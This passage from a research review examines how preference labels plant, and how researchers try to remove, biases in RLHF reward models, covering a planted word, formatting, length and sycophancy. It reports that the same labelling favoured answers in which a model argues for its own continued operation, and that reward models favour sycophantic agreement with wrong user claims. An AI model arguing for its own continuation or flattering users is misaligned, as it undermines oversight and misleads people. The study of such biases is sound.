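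The gap may be modest partly because most mixed pairs were easy to judge. When GPT-4.1 ranked an answer with the word first and one without it last, Gemini 3 Pro agreed in 99.8% of cases. Once a reward model can separate such answers by quality, adding a bonus for the word does little to reduce the training loss.

More labels of the same kind would probably not have removed the bias. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analysed DPO for simple policies that score an answer as a weighted sum of fixed features, assuming that only some of the features affect the preference. An irrelevant feature can predict the label directly or through a feature that does matter, as in the artificial data of *Selective Tie Learning*. Moya and colleagues attribute both routes to the distribution that the pairs come from, so a larger sample doesn't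 remove them. Both routes apply to the word "AI", though the analysis doesn't cover neural reward models.

The same labelling procedure also favoured traits that are less harmless than a word. Hahm and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine other traits, including promotion of a brand, praise of militarism and arguments by the model for its own continued operation. The trait appeared only in the preferred answer in 32% to 43% of pairs, and only in the rejected answer in at most 1.5%. The judge, GPT-4.1, had instructions to consider harmlessness, but it could only rank the answers it was given, and those without the trait were usually worse.

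### Weakening the link between the word and quality

If the word has an advantage because it appears in better answers, that advantage should disappear when answers with and without the word are equally good. Hahm and colleagues tested this by making two more versions of the language model. In one, answers with the word were only slightly better than the others, and in the other the difference was negligible. They repeated the labelling and reward model training for each version, then measured how often the answers selected by best-of-n sampling contained the word.

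| Link between word and quality | Word only in preferred answer | Word only in rejected answer | Consistency | Word's rate with one answer | Word's rate with best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 41.21% | 0.12% | 99.7% | 20% | 60% |
| Weak | 22.56% | 0.66% | 97.2% | 11.0% | 33.2% |
| Negligible | 5.74% | 9.21% | 38.4% | not reported | no rise |

When the word has a negligible link to better answers, the labels slightly disfavor it, which fits GPT-4.1's preference on matched pairs. This version serves as a control because it uses the same word, judge and training procedure as the other two. The word did not spread. The three versions also differ in overall answer quality, so the link is not the only possible explanation, but it is the most likely one.

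The weak link had a surprisingly large effect. Although answers with the word were only slightly better, best-of-16 sampling tripled the word's rate, as it did with the strong link, and consistency was still 97.2%.

Part of the reason may be how the researchers chose the pairs. Suppose that two of the four answers to a prompt contain the word, that an answer with the word beats one without it 75% of the time, and that the rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to longer lists. If only one of the top and bottom answers contains the word, that answer is the top one 88% of the time. Keeping only the top and bottom answers therefore raises the log-odds in favour of the word from 1.1 to 2.0. This makes the link between the word and the label stronger than in ordinary comparisons, even before a reward model is trained. Many developers build pairs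 this way, so the calculation also applies to natural features that go along with quality.

Other versions of the experiment gave similar results. With a different starting model, Llama-3.1-8B, best-of-16 sampling raised the word's rate from 24.4% to 78.2%. The main model used the word much more on some prompts than on others, so on many prompts the reward model had little to choose from. In a version that used the word about equally often on all prompts, the rate rose from 45.4% to 97.2%.

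### Mixing a few such pairs into ordinary data

In the main experiment, 41% of the training pairs favoured the word, far more than most accidental biases would affect. Hahm and colleagues therefore also trained reward models on datasets where 0%, 3% or 5% of the pairs had the word only in the preferred answer and the rest came from the original HH-RLHF data. When they used these models for best-of-n sampling, the word became more common at 5%, about as much as with the full dataset, but not at 3%.

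This threshold appears to conflict with the format experiments of Zhang and colleagues, in which planted pairs making up well under 1% of the data were enough to shift the reward model, but the two experiments measured different things. Zhang and colleagues counted wins on matched pairs, where even a tiny bonus for a format decides the result. The threshold here was measured with best-of-n sampling, where the bonus has to outweigh every other difference between the sampled answers. A reward model trained on the 3% mixture could favour the word on most matched pairs without the word often changing which answer is selected. Hahm and colleagues report no matched-pair results for the mixtures, so this is untested.

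In each pair that Zhang and colleagues planted, the two answers differed only in format, which gives the pair an unusually strong effect. In the mixtures, the preferred answer was usually better as well, so each pair did less to train the reward model to favor the marker. Zhang and colleagues also deleted the other pairs that contained the format, while the ordinary HH-RLHF pairs may include some in which the answer with "AI" was rejected.

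Percentages may also exaggerate the difference, since the two experiments may have needed similar numbers of pairs. The format experiments used doses of 0.35% and 0.70%, or roughly 250 and 500 pairs. If the mixtures in the other experiment were as large as the main dataset of 5,120 pairs, a 5% dose would be about 256 pairs.

The 5% figure is not a precise threshold, because the experiment tested only two doses above zero. Variation between training runs could also explain part of the steep jump from no visible effect at 3% to the full effect at 5%. The paper doesn't name the policy that wrote the answers. If it was the adjusted model, the lack of an effect at 0% is puzzling, because any reward model that recognises quality should then select the word more often.

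### Reward models that do not favour the word

To check this, Hahm and colleagues tested four public reward models that had no connection to their data on the same kind of matched pairs. All four gave higher scores to the version without the word. Yet when the researchers used each reward model for best-of-n sampling from the adjusted model, the word still appeared more often as n increased.

The table shows why. It compares the word's average effect on the score in matched pairs with the average score difference between the adjusted model's own answers that contain the word and those that don't. Reward models use different scales, so only the signs and the proportions within a row are comparable.

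| Reward model | Win rate of the word on matched pairs | Score difference on matched pairs | Score difference on the adjusted model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the biased labels | 76.9% | +0.61 | +8.48 |
| Skywork-Reward | 24.2% | −4.52 | +31.06 |
| SARM | 13.8% | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| URM | 12.9% | −1.57 | +6.54 |
| QRM | 30.3% | −0.36 | +1.02 |

The outside reward models give an answer a lower score when the word is added and nothing else changes. But the adjusted model's answers with the word are so much better than those without it that they still score higher, so selecting for quality also selects for the word.

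The biased reward model scores answers with the word 8.48 points higher than answers without it, but the word itself adds only 0.61 to the score in matched pairs. Another model wrote the matched pairs, so the word's effect may be different in the adjusted model's answers. Still, the comparison also suggests that most of the rise under best-of-n sampling would have happened without any bias in the reward model.

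Reber and colleagues isolate this kind of confusion by testing one fixed reward model on sets of film reviews that differ in how often the positive reviews are also long.

Hahm and colleagues also tested the opposite case, a biased reward model with a policy that has no link between the word and quality. For the policies, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on ordinary conversations. They checked for a link using best-of-n sampling with SARM, one of the outside reward models, and the word's rate fell slightly for both models between n = 4 and n = 16. They then trained reward models on the biased labels and trained the two policies against them with PPO. At the checkpoint with the best answers, the word's rate had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% for Qwen and from 11.0% to 15.0% for Llama.

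| Policy | Reward model | Change in the word's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Word goes along with quality | Trained on the biased labels | 20% to 60% (best of 16), about 19% to 100% (PPO) |
| Word goes along with quality | Four outside models | Rose with n for all four (best-of-n) |
| No link | Trained on the biased labels | 10.0% to 21.4% and 11.0% to 15.0% (PPO) |
| No link | SARM | 15.6% to 13.4% and 17.6% to 14.8% (best of 4 to best of 16) |

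The word's rate rose in every combination except the one in which the policy lacked the link and the reward model lacked the bias. A researcher therefore can't tell from an increase in the word's rate whether the reward model is biased. That requires testing the reward model on matched pairs or using it with a policy that has no such link.

The evidence that the bias transfers to other policies is stronger for Qwen than for Llama. If the rates come from 500 prompts, as in the main experiment, the rise is about five standard errors for Qwen and just under two for Llama. There is also no PPO run with a reward model trained on unbiased labels, and training for harmlessness could raise the word's rate by itself, because language models sometimes write "As an AI" when they decline a request. The SARM test makes this explanation less likely, but best-of-n sampling changes a policy's answers much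 less than PPO can.

### Whether this happens without planting

Hahm and colleagues created the link between the word and better answers on purpose, and they state that whether such a link arises in ordinary training is still an open question. For it to arise naturally, a language model's better answers would have to share a feature that the raters don't care about.

A close natural counterpart comes from a shortcut that some developers use to avoid paying for a judge. They collect answers from a larger and a smaller model of the same family and always label the larger model's answer as preferred. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that the larger model's writing habits then predict the label. If it uses a feature in a share p of its answers and the smaller model in a share q, guessing from the feature alone gets the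 label right with probability

½ + ½ · |p − q|

Pairs whose answers don't differ in the feature count as coin flips. If the larger model uses bold in 60% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, a guess based on bold is right 65% of the time, although nobody has expressed a preference for bold. Adding more prompts doesn't change this. The overall figure can also hide stronger effects within subjects. If one model uses a feature more in mathematics and the other uses it more in coding, the two differences can cancel out in the total.

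Curci and colleagues found that the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was longer varied widely between datasets. It was 82% when Qwen3-4B supplied the preferred answers and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, 87% for a pair of Gemma models, and 44% to 48% for two pairs of OLMo models. It was 55% in a comparison dataset with answers from many models and a language model as judge.

They then tested formatting on school mathematics problems, using a simple classifier that saw only style features such as bold text, excluding length. For one of the OLMo pairs, the classifier scored a preferred answer above a rejected one 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For another pair of models, the figure was 100%.

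Policies trained with DPO on such pairs learned to predict the labels much better than policies trained on the judged dataset, but they improved less on benchmarks, as one would expect if they had learned style instead of quality. The researchers did not remove the style features and retrain, because the relevant features vary between subjects and can't all be listed in advance. Instead, they drew answers from nine models, again without a judge. This improved the average benchmark score for three of the four policies they trained, though the gains stayed well below those from the judged data.

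If better models tend to share a habit, such as writing longer answers, using many models doesn't remove the link between that habit and better answers. Curci and colleagues do not settle this case, which is the closest to what Hahm and colleagues planted. Even a fair judge would not remove the link, because it would still prefer the better models' answers.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tests whether reward models give higher scores to answers that are more typical of one language model's writing than of other models' writing. It implicates the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, which supplied much of the text in widely used preference collections, and suggests that reward models trained on such data may reward a recognisable style. The evidence is correlational, and answers typical of a strong model may also be better answers.

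## Experiments that take a bias out of the labels

To test whether labels caused a reward model's existing bias, an experimenter removes the bias from the labels, retrains the model, and compares the original and retrained models on the same matched pairs. Planting a bias in the labels shows only what effect labels can have on a reward model.

If the bias disappears, the reward model needed something in the original labels to acquire it. Raters may not have preferred the feature itself, since it may only have been more common in better answers. The bias can also disappear because the altered data teaches the reward model very little about anything, so the experimenter has to check that the new model can still tell good answers from bad ones. If some of the bias remains, it may come from the pretrained model, the training, or another feature that correlates with the removed one, as detail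 does with length.

The planted prefix of Li and colleagues, "Yes, you are right.", gives a simple case. In three of their nine datasets the prefix was in the preferred answer 50% of the time, so the labels neither favoured nor opposed it. They tested each reward model on ordinary pairs and on pairs with the prefix added to the worse answer. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a standard reward model gained or lost with the prefix there:

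| Prevalence | Consistency 30% | Consistency 50% | Consistency 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +5.5 | −0.8 | −2.1 |
| 40% | +2.9 | −2.2 | −1.8 |
| 80% | +8.4 | −1.0 | −6.7 |

A reward model that favours the prefix should lose accuracy when the worse answer has it. The models lost up to 6.7 points when the labels favoured the prefix and gained up to 8.4 when the labels opposed it. With neutral labels, all three runs lost one or two points, so little or no preference was left. That small loss could reflect a slight preference from pretraining, or it could be chance. The two accuracies probably come from different test pairs, because the paper's overall accuracy is close to their average weighted by prevalence. Using different pairs would add noise to each difference.

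A natural bias is harder to neutralise because nobody placed the feature by coin flip. An experimenter has four main ways to try, and each changes something besides the bias:

| Method | What the experimenter does | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting | Drops every pair in which an answer has the feature | There is less data, and the prompts that call for the feature go too |
| Balancing | Drops pairs until answers with the feature win as often as they lose | There is less data, and the correction can be too weak or too strong |
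| Relabelling | Keeps the text and reverses or regenerates labels | Some correct labels become wrong |
| Adding counterexamples | Adds pairs in which the answer with the feature loses | The old labels stay, and the new ones can plant the opposite bias |

### Deleting the pairs that contain the feature

Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on all of their 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs and another after deleting every pair in which an answer contained bold text or a list. This removed 57% of the pairs and left about 31,000. Lists account for nearly all of the deletions because they were about 20 times as common as bold text, which appeared in fewer than 2% of answers.

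The researchers also measured accuracy on RewardBench, a public benchmark of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. They first removed the test pairs in which only one answer had a format, so that a preference for formats could not affect the result. The last row of the table shows the result of a different remedy, which keeps all the data and changes the training.

| Reward model | Bold win rate | List win rate | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
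|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Pairs with formats deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| All pairs, corrected training | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

Deletion brought both win rates down to about 50%, so the strong preferences depended on the deleted pairs. The starting model's tendency to write bold text was not enough by itself to make the reward model favour bold. The experiment can't show whether formatted answers were preferred for their formatting or their quality, because deletion removes the evidence for both.

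The accuracy loss also has more than one possible cause. The reward model trained on less than half the data, and on fewer prompts that call for a list, such as requests for instructions. Those prompts may teach it something about quality that others don't. A run that deleted 57% of the pairs at random would show how much of the loss comes from having less data.

The corrected training makes a third explanation unlikely, namely that the preference for formats was helping the model judge well. The reward model produces a quality score and a format score, and their sum is fitted to the labels. An extra term in the loss pushes the quality score's correlation with the number of bold words or list items towards zero, and the format score's correlation towards a high value. The resulting model had almost no preference for either format and was about as accurate as the original. Rare features caused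 problems, however. Most batches of training pairs contained no bold text, which made the correlation unstable, and an early version that corrected only for bold cut accuracy on chat from 98.3% to 84.2%. Grouping the pairs with bold text together solved most of this.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless argue that deletion doesn't fully remove a format bias, because the filtered baseline in their planting experiment had a 57.5% win rate for bold. A remaining bias would be evidence of influence from the pretrained model, but the other filtered run started from the same pretrained model and scored 49.0%. The two runs average 53%, with a standard error of 2.5 to 3.5 points, depending on how similarly the two models scored the shared set of 200 matched pairs. That average is not distinguishable from 50%, so the models may have inherited a small preference for bold text, but the data don't establish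 it.

Li and colleagues also list results for deletion and for the corrected training, but these figures, like theirs for a standard reward model, match the table above to the first decimal place. The deletion result therefore still comes from only one group's runs.

### Balancing wins and losses

*A Long Way to Go* describes a gentler way to remove a length bias from labels. Its three datasets were labeled differently. In WebGPT, people compared answers to open questions. In Stack, votes on a technical question-and-answer site decided which answer was better. In RLCD, the labels came from the prompts, not from comparing answers. A language model wrote the preferred answer under a normal prompt and the rejected one under a prompt that asked, for example, for unhelpful output. Always choosing the longer answer would match the label 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD.

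To balance the data, the researchers sorted pairs by the difference in length, in steps of ten tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They then dropped pairs at random until the preferred answer was, say, 20 tokens longer exactly as often as it was 20 tokens shorter. They measured the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs and the correlation between score and length across eight answers to the same prompt:

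| Dataset | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, balanced | Length correlation, original | Length correlation, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 70% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The preference for length therefore remained after balancing in one dataset out of three. The WebGPT result is weak evidence, because a model with 52.6% accuracy has learned almost nothing, and a model that scores at random has no length bias either. Stack is better evidence that the labels were the source of the bias, because the correlation vanished while the reward model kept some of its accuracy. A policy trained against this reward model with PPO wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 203 before training and 257 with the standard reward model. Language models standing in for human raters preferred its answers to the standard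 policy's 57% of the time.

RLCD has no raters, so its labels can't contain a rater's taste for long answers, yet the reward model trained on it still favored them. To test their idea that a few easy examples teach the preference for length, the researchers retrained on about half of each dataset, keeping the pairs on which an earlier reward model had low confidence. The length correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD. Accuracy fell on all three, by more than ten points on Stack. Easy examples may explain part of the bias, but most of it remained on WebGPT and RLCD after they were removed.

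A simpler explanation for the RLCD result is that the test doesn't isolate length. The eight answers to a prompt also differ in other ways, and a reward model that has learned to favor effort and information will score the longer ones higher even if length itself has no effect. Prompts that ask for unhelpful output probably produce training pairs that differ in effort and information. Testing the reward model on matched pairs that differ only in padding would settle the question.

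The pretrained model is a less likely cause of the length bias, because starting from one does not by itself make a reward model favour length. The same researchers trained a reward model on harmlessness labels and found a correlation of about −0.3 between reward and length, perhaps because a short refusal is often the harmless answer.

Balancing also makes accuracy hard to interpret. If the held-out pairs still favour longer answers, a reward model that stops using length as a clue will score worse on them even if it judges quality just as well. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by splitting the test set into pairs where the preferred answer was longer and pairs where it was shorter. The preferred answer was longer in 58% of pairs, so ranking by length alone would get 58% right overall. The corrected reward model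 lost accuracy where the preferred answer was longer and gained where it was shorter, with a slight loss overall.

### Why equal counts can leave a bias or plant one

A dataset may be biased even if the marked answer wins half of the mixed pairs. The examples from the theory section, where quality adds 2 to the log-odds of the better answer, show why.

Suppose that the marker adds 0.62 to an answer's log-odds of being preferred by raters, and that a coin flip decides which answer has the marker. The marked answer wins 57% of mixed pairs, which is a log-odds of 0.27. Randomly dropping marked wins until they equal marked losses lowers the log-odds of a marked win by 0.27 in every kind of mixed pair, whether or not the marked answer is the better one. A reward model that judges quality perfectly then learns a gap of 0.62 − 0.27 = 0.35 between marked and unmarked answers of equal quality. More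 than half of the bias remains, even though marked answers now win exactly half of the mixed pairs.

Suppose instead that raters ignore the marker, but it appears on the better answer in 70% of mixed pairs. The marked answer wins 65% of the time, a log-odds of 0.63. Balancing subtracts 0.63 from the gap between marked and unmarked answers of equal quality, which should be zero, so a model that otherwise measures quality well learns to penalise the marker.

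An experimenter could also reverse some of the marked wins and keep all the pairs. With 65.5% wins for list answers, the figure that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in their sample, this would mean reversing 155 labels in every 1,000 mixed pairs. The table gives the gap that a perfect judge of quality would learn in the two examples:

| Why the marked answer wins | Original labels | After dropping marked wins | After reversing marked wins |
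|---|---|---|---|
| Raters like the marker, and a coin flip places it | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Raters ignore the marker, which is usually on the better answer | 0 | −0.63 | −0.78 |

In the coin-flip example, reversing labels completely removes the raters' bias. But the reversed labels are often wrong about quality, and this noise lowers the effect of quality that the reward model learns from 2 to about 1.5. When the marker is correlated with better answers, reversing labels does more damage than dropping them. A reward model that can't detect quality would learn a gap of zero from every corrected dataset, so a weak model can make a bad correction look good.

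The right correction therefore depends on why responses with the feature win, which is what the experiment is meant to find out. Showing matched pairs to the original raters would answer this, but those raters are usually unavailable.

Preference data can also be relabelled with a reward model that has been corrected for bias. Zhao and colleagues did this to train policies. They first trained an ordinary reward model, then trained a small second network to predict its scores from answer length alone. The two networks were then trained in turns, with the reward model penalised when its scores agreed with the predictions from length. The predicted score changed steeply with length for short answers and more gradually for long ones, so a fixed penalty per word would correct too much at some lengths and too little at others.

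They then replaced the human labels on 8,000 preference pairs, marking as preferred whichever answer the corrected reward model scored higher. Policies trained on these labels with DPO wrote shorter answers and won more often in a comparison that adjusts for length. This shows that the correction carried over to the policy. It doesn't test whether the human labels had caused the length bias, because the new labels differ from the old ones in more than their treatment of length and include any mistakes the corrected model makes.

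### Adding pairs in which the feature loses

In the most detailed experiment of this kind, Bharadwaj and colleagues first tested four public reward models, all trained on the Skywork collection, for bias toward five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones). They made matched pairs with the double-rewriting method of Reber and colleagues, then counted how often each model and the majority of three human raters chose different answers.

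The reward models and the human raters disagreed on 39.4% of pairs on average. Disagreement was highest for vagueness and jargon, at more than half of the pairs, and lowest for structure, at 12.6%. The reward models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, and people did so nearly as often. The reward models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. For jargon the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%, so the reward models chose the answer with more jargon far more often than people did, though still less than half the time.

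The training labels are biased in the same direction for some features. In the sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one answer had jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time. The figure for structure was 65.5%. Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured the correlation between a feature's presence and the choice of answer. On the matched pairs, it averaged −0.12 over the five features for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. They conclude that reward models may turn subtle artefacts in the data into much stronger preferences.

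The correlations are weak evidence for that conclusion. The −0.12 comes from newly recruited raters, not the training labels, and the +0.36 is based on yes-or-no choices, which have the same threshold effect as a win rate. A reward model that faithfully copied the 65.5% preference for structure would give structured answers an average bonus of 0.64. If that bonus had a standard deviation of 0.5 across answers, the model would choose the structured answer 90% of the time, almost exactly what the researchers observed. The result is compatible with copying, and the experiment has no measurement on the scale of the labels that could rule out copying.

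To reduce the biases, the researchers added counterexamples. They looked in the Skywork data for pairs in which neither answer showed the feature. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer to add it, for instance by making the answer more technical, and the original preferred answer stayed preferred. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per feature, plus 250 ordinary pairs for structure and for jargon to keep the data from drifting too far. Then they trained the existing reward models further on these pairs. The table shows the change in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

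| Feature | Counterexamples | Change in win rate | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 1,000 | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | 750 | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | 1,000 | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | 500 | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | 750 | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

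Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, but both intervals include zero, so these increases could be chance. The intervals treat the tests before and after as separate samples, but both tests used the same pairs, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller. Another caveat is that the researchers made the human judgements for vagueness themselves, because the questions needed expert knowledge, and they knew what the study was about.

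These gains and losses are what one would expect from the design. The feature loses every added pair, so the counterexamples have a consistency of 0%. Labels like these give the feature's bonus no neutral point to settle at, so more training keeps lowering it, past zero if training continues. In effect, the researchers planted the opposite bias. Where the reward models rewarded a feature much more than people preferred it, as with vagueness, lowering the bonus brought the models closer to people's preferences. For structure, the models already matched people's strong preference for the structured version, so lowering the bonus moved them away from it. Bharadwaj and colleagues give the same explanation, and add that the reward models initially favored sycophantic answers less than the raters did.

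Adding the feature to the preferred answer in half of the new pairs would avoid this. So would the coin-flip pairs of Moya and colleagues, which move the bonus towards zero but not past it. The bonus for structure still shouldn't be zero, because the raters also preferred structure.

GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected answers, so any trace of its rewriting also predicts the label. A reward model could learn to penalise that trace along with the jargon. The matched pairs wouldn't reveal this, because both answers in each pair are rewrites. The steady RewardBench scores suggest that the effect, if it exists, does little harm on ordinary comparisons.

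Adding counterexamples reduces a bias whatever its source. A thousand pairs in which vague answers lose will lower the score of vague answers whether the bias came from the Skywork labels, the pretrained model or the training process. The success of counterexamples is therefore not evidence that the labels caused the bias. Deletion and balancing, despite their drawbacks, do provide evidence about whether the labels were responsible.

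Correcting several features at once worked about as well. With 500 counterexamples each for length, jargon and vagueness, the win rate for length fell from 60.1% to 45.2% and for vagueness from about 61% to 38.5%, while the RewardBench score fell by about 0.9%. But counterexamples aimed at some biases can leave others in place or make them worse. Zhang and colleagues tested OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX that other researchers had trained further on data designed to counter several known biases, but not format biases. Its win rate for bold was 77.5%, compared with 95.5% for FsfairX, but its win rate for lists was 84.0%, compared with 68.5%.

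Adding pairs unrelated to the feature can also help. To make the reward model attend to the prompt, *A Long Way to Go* paired answers that had lost their original comparisons with winning answers to other prompts, and labeled the losing answers as preferred because they at least addressed the question. Adding about 25% more data of this kind cut the length correlation from 0.72 to 0.35 on WebGPT, from 0.55 to 0.37 on Stack and from 0.67 to 0.43 on RLCD, with no loss of accuracy on any dataset. In all three datasets the winning answer tends to be longer, so the shorter answer was probably preferred in most of the new pairs, and part of the gain may come from a mild preference for brevity in the new labels.

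### Leaving the labels alone and limiting what the model can learn

The remaining approach keeps the biased labels but prevents the reward model from learning the bias in them. Zhang and colleagues' two-score method does this, and so does a method from Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues train a small classifier to guess the biased feature, such as whether the preferred answer is the longer one, from the reward model's internal activations. The reward model gets a larger penalty the better the classifier guesses, so it learns to predict the labels from activations that reveal little about length. They train the two networks in alternation because the penalty works only while the classifier is good at detecting the feature.

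On the hardest of their prefix datasets, with a prevalence of 80% and a consistency of 70%, accuracy on pairs where the worse answer had the prefix rose from 79.7% to 86.2%. Accuracy on clean pairs rose slightly, from 86.4% to 87.2%. The correlation between score and length fell slightly, from 0.53 to 0.47. The win rates were 51.2% for bold and 52.0% for lists. Accuracy on three of the four RewardBench categories was higher than with the corrected training in the earlier table. That comparison is not like for like, because Li and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 and the figures that match those of Zhang and colleagues come from Llama 3.

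These methods need someone to name the feature in advance. *From Constitutions to Control* describes an alternative that restricts the reward model to a list of named behaviours. The researchers turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 scoring criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, and used 89 of them. A language model scores each answer on every criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores, with weights fitted to preference rankings. A bias can enter this reward only through the weight on some criterion, which people can see and change.

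The researchers tried this on sycophancy and gender bias. A language model judged how sycophantic an answer was by comparing it with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. The fitted weights rewarded sycophancy. When the researchers replaced that reward with a penalty, the trained models' answers depended much less on the user's beliefs, including on topics that were not in the training data. The researchers also trained reward models on preference labels that contained a gender bias. Ordinary reward models largely reproduced the bias, while the reward built from criteria reproduced much less of it.

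The same paper cites research on biased labels in other settings, which found that information can improve predictions of a flawed label while worsening predictions of the outcome people care about. Its example is a health-care system that used spending as a proxy for medical need and so allocated care unequally by race. Held-out preference pairs are therefore a poor test of whether a bias has been removed from a reward model, because a model without the bias should get some of them wrong.

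A reward built from named criteria can still pick up bias from the labels. Suppose raters mark down assertive answers when the prompt mentions a woman. A reward with no criterion for gender can't learn that rule, but it can learn a lower weight for assertiveness on all prompts, which would apply a weaker form of the raters' bias to every answer it scores.

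## What planted biases can and cannot show about natural ones

Nobody planted the biases in the reward models that developers use. To apply the planting experiments to them, a researcher has to make an argument with two premises:

1. Reward models learn a planted bias of a known size in a certain way.
2. Natural biases resemble the planted one in every respect that affects learning.

If reward models learn planted biases, and natural biases resemble planted ones, then reward models learn natural biases in the same way. The experiments with bold text, lists and the word "AI" are reasonable evidence that reward models learn planted biases, at least for the few markers and pretrained models that researchers have tried. They can't show that natural biases resemble planted ones, because they contain no natural bias to compare with. Natural features may differ from planted ones because they tend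 to win comparisons less consistently, can be harder to detect and often go along with quality. Raters may also have good reasons to like them, and the pretrained model may already favour or disfavour them.

### Natural features win less often but appear in more pairs

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) measures how well simple rules explain real preference labels. A language model reads the labelled pairs and proposes rules to explain them, such as "select the response that provides a numbered list format". A language model then checks each rule against every pair. In the table, the first figure is the share of relevant pairs in which the rule picks the answer people preferred, and the figure in brackets is the share of all pairs to which the rule applies. These roughly correspond to consistency and prevalence.

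| Rule | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the overly long answer | 52.2% (80.4%) | 57.1% (97.1%) | 57.7% (96.9%) |
| Prefer the answer with a numbered list | 73.4% (12.2%) | 62.3% (45.5%) | 71.6% (17.7%) |

The figures depend on what GPT-4o-mini classified as overly long, but all are far from the unanimous labels of the format experiments. *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compared human raters with language model judges on multilingual data, also found only a slight preference for longer answers. When two answers differed by 40 to 100 words, the judges chose the longer one about 60% of the time, and the human raters did so slightly more often.

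A consistency of 57.7% corresponds to a bonus of 0.31 points between otherwise equal answers, and 73.4% to a bonus of 1.01. Unanimous labels set no upper limit on the bonus, so experiments that use them probably overstate the bonus that labels give a natural feature.

Natural features appear in far more pairs than planted ones, though each natural pair has less effect. Out of every 1,000 pairs in Chatbot Arena, answers with numbered lists win about 112 more than they lose. In the format experiments, the highest dose of bold text with a known win rate gave bold a surplus of about seven wins per 1,000 pairs. A reward model may therefore learn a natural bias more reliably than a planted one, while giving the feature a smaller bonus. To test this, an experimenter could plant a marker at consistencies of 55%, 65% and 75%, each at prevalences of 10%, 50% and 90%.

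### Some natural features are harder to detect

A planted phrase is a fair stand-in for length or bold text because a reward model can detect all of these without understanding the text. Detecting agreement with a false claim requires knowledge that the claim is false, so a planted phrase is a poor stand-in for it.

*One Bias After Another* offers a rough way to separate the two kinds. Its researchers tested five public reward models for biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty, the order of answer options, sycophancy and the writing style of particular language models. They then tried to remove each bias without retraining. For uncertainty, they collected the reward model's internal activations for answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and for the same answers without the hedge. The difference between the two averages gives a direction p, which they scaled to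 length one. They then removed that direction from every activation h before the model computed its score:

h′ = h − α(p · h)p

Here α sets the strength of the correction, and α = 1 removes the direction completely.

The length test used school mathematics questions, each with a short correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length and a correct answer of about 477 words. A reward model unaffected by length should prefer the correct answer equally often whether it is short or long. An older model based on DeBERTa chose the correct answer no more often than chance when it was short, but usually chose it when it was long. Several newer models instead preferred short wrong answers to long correct ones. In both cases, the correction narrowed the gap between how often the models chose the short and long correct answers.

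The correction also reduced the penalty for expressing uncertainty, which had lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained a hedge. The correction for answer order significantly reduced that bias in three of the five models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, was 70.1% before the corrections and at least 69.3% after each one.

Sycophancy was resistant to the same treatment. The researchers selected questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five models agreed with the wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement could not reduce this without causing other problems, such as less agreement with users who were right. The researchers also class the bias towards particular writing styles as resistant, because style is mixed up with content.

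A planted opening phrase, such as the one Li and colleagues used, is probably closer to the hedge than to real sycophancy. But a bias that is hard to remove isn't necessarily hard to learn. Agreement may resist correction because agreeing with the user is often right, rather than because reward models struggle to detect it. An experimenter could separate these explanations by planting a fixed phrase, fifty paraphrases of it, and agreement with false claims, all at the same consistency, and comparing the bonuses the reward model learns for each. I expect the bonus for false agreement to be smallest in weak models.

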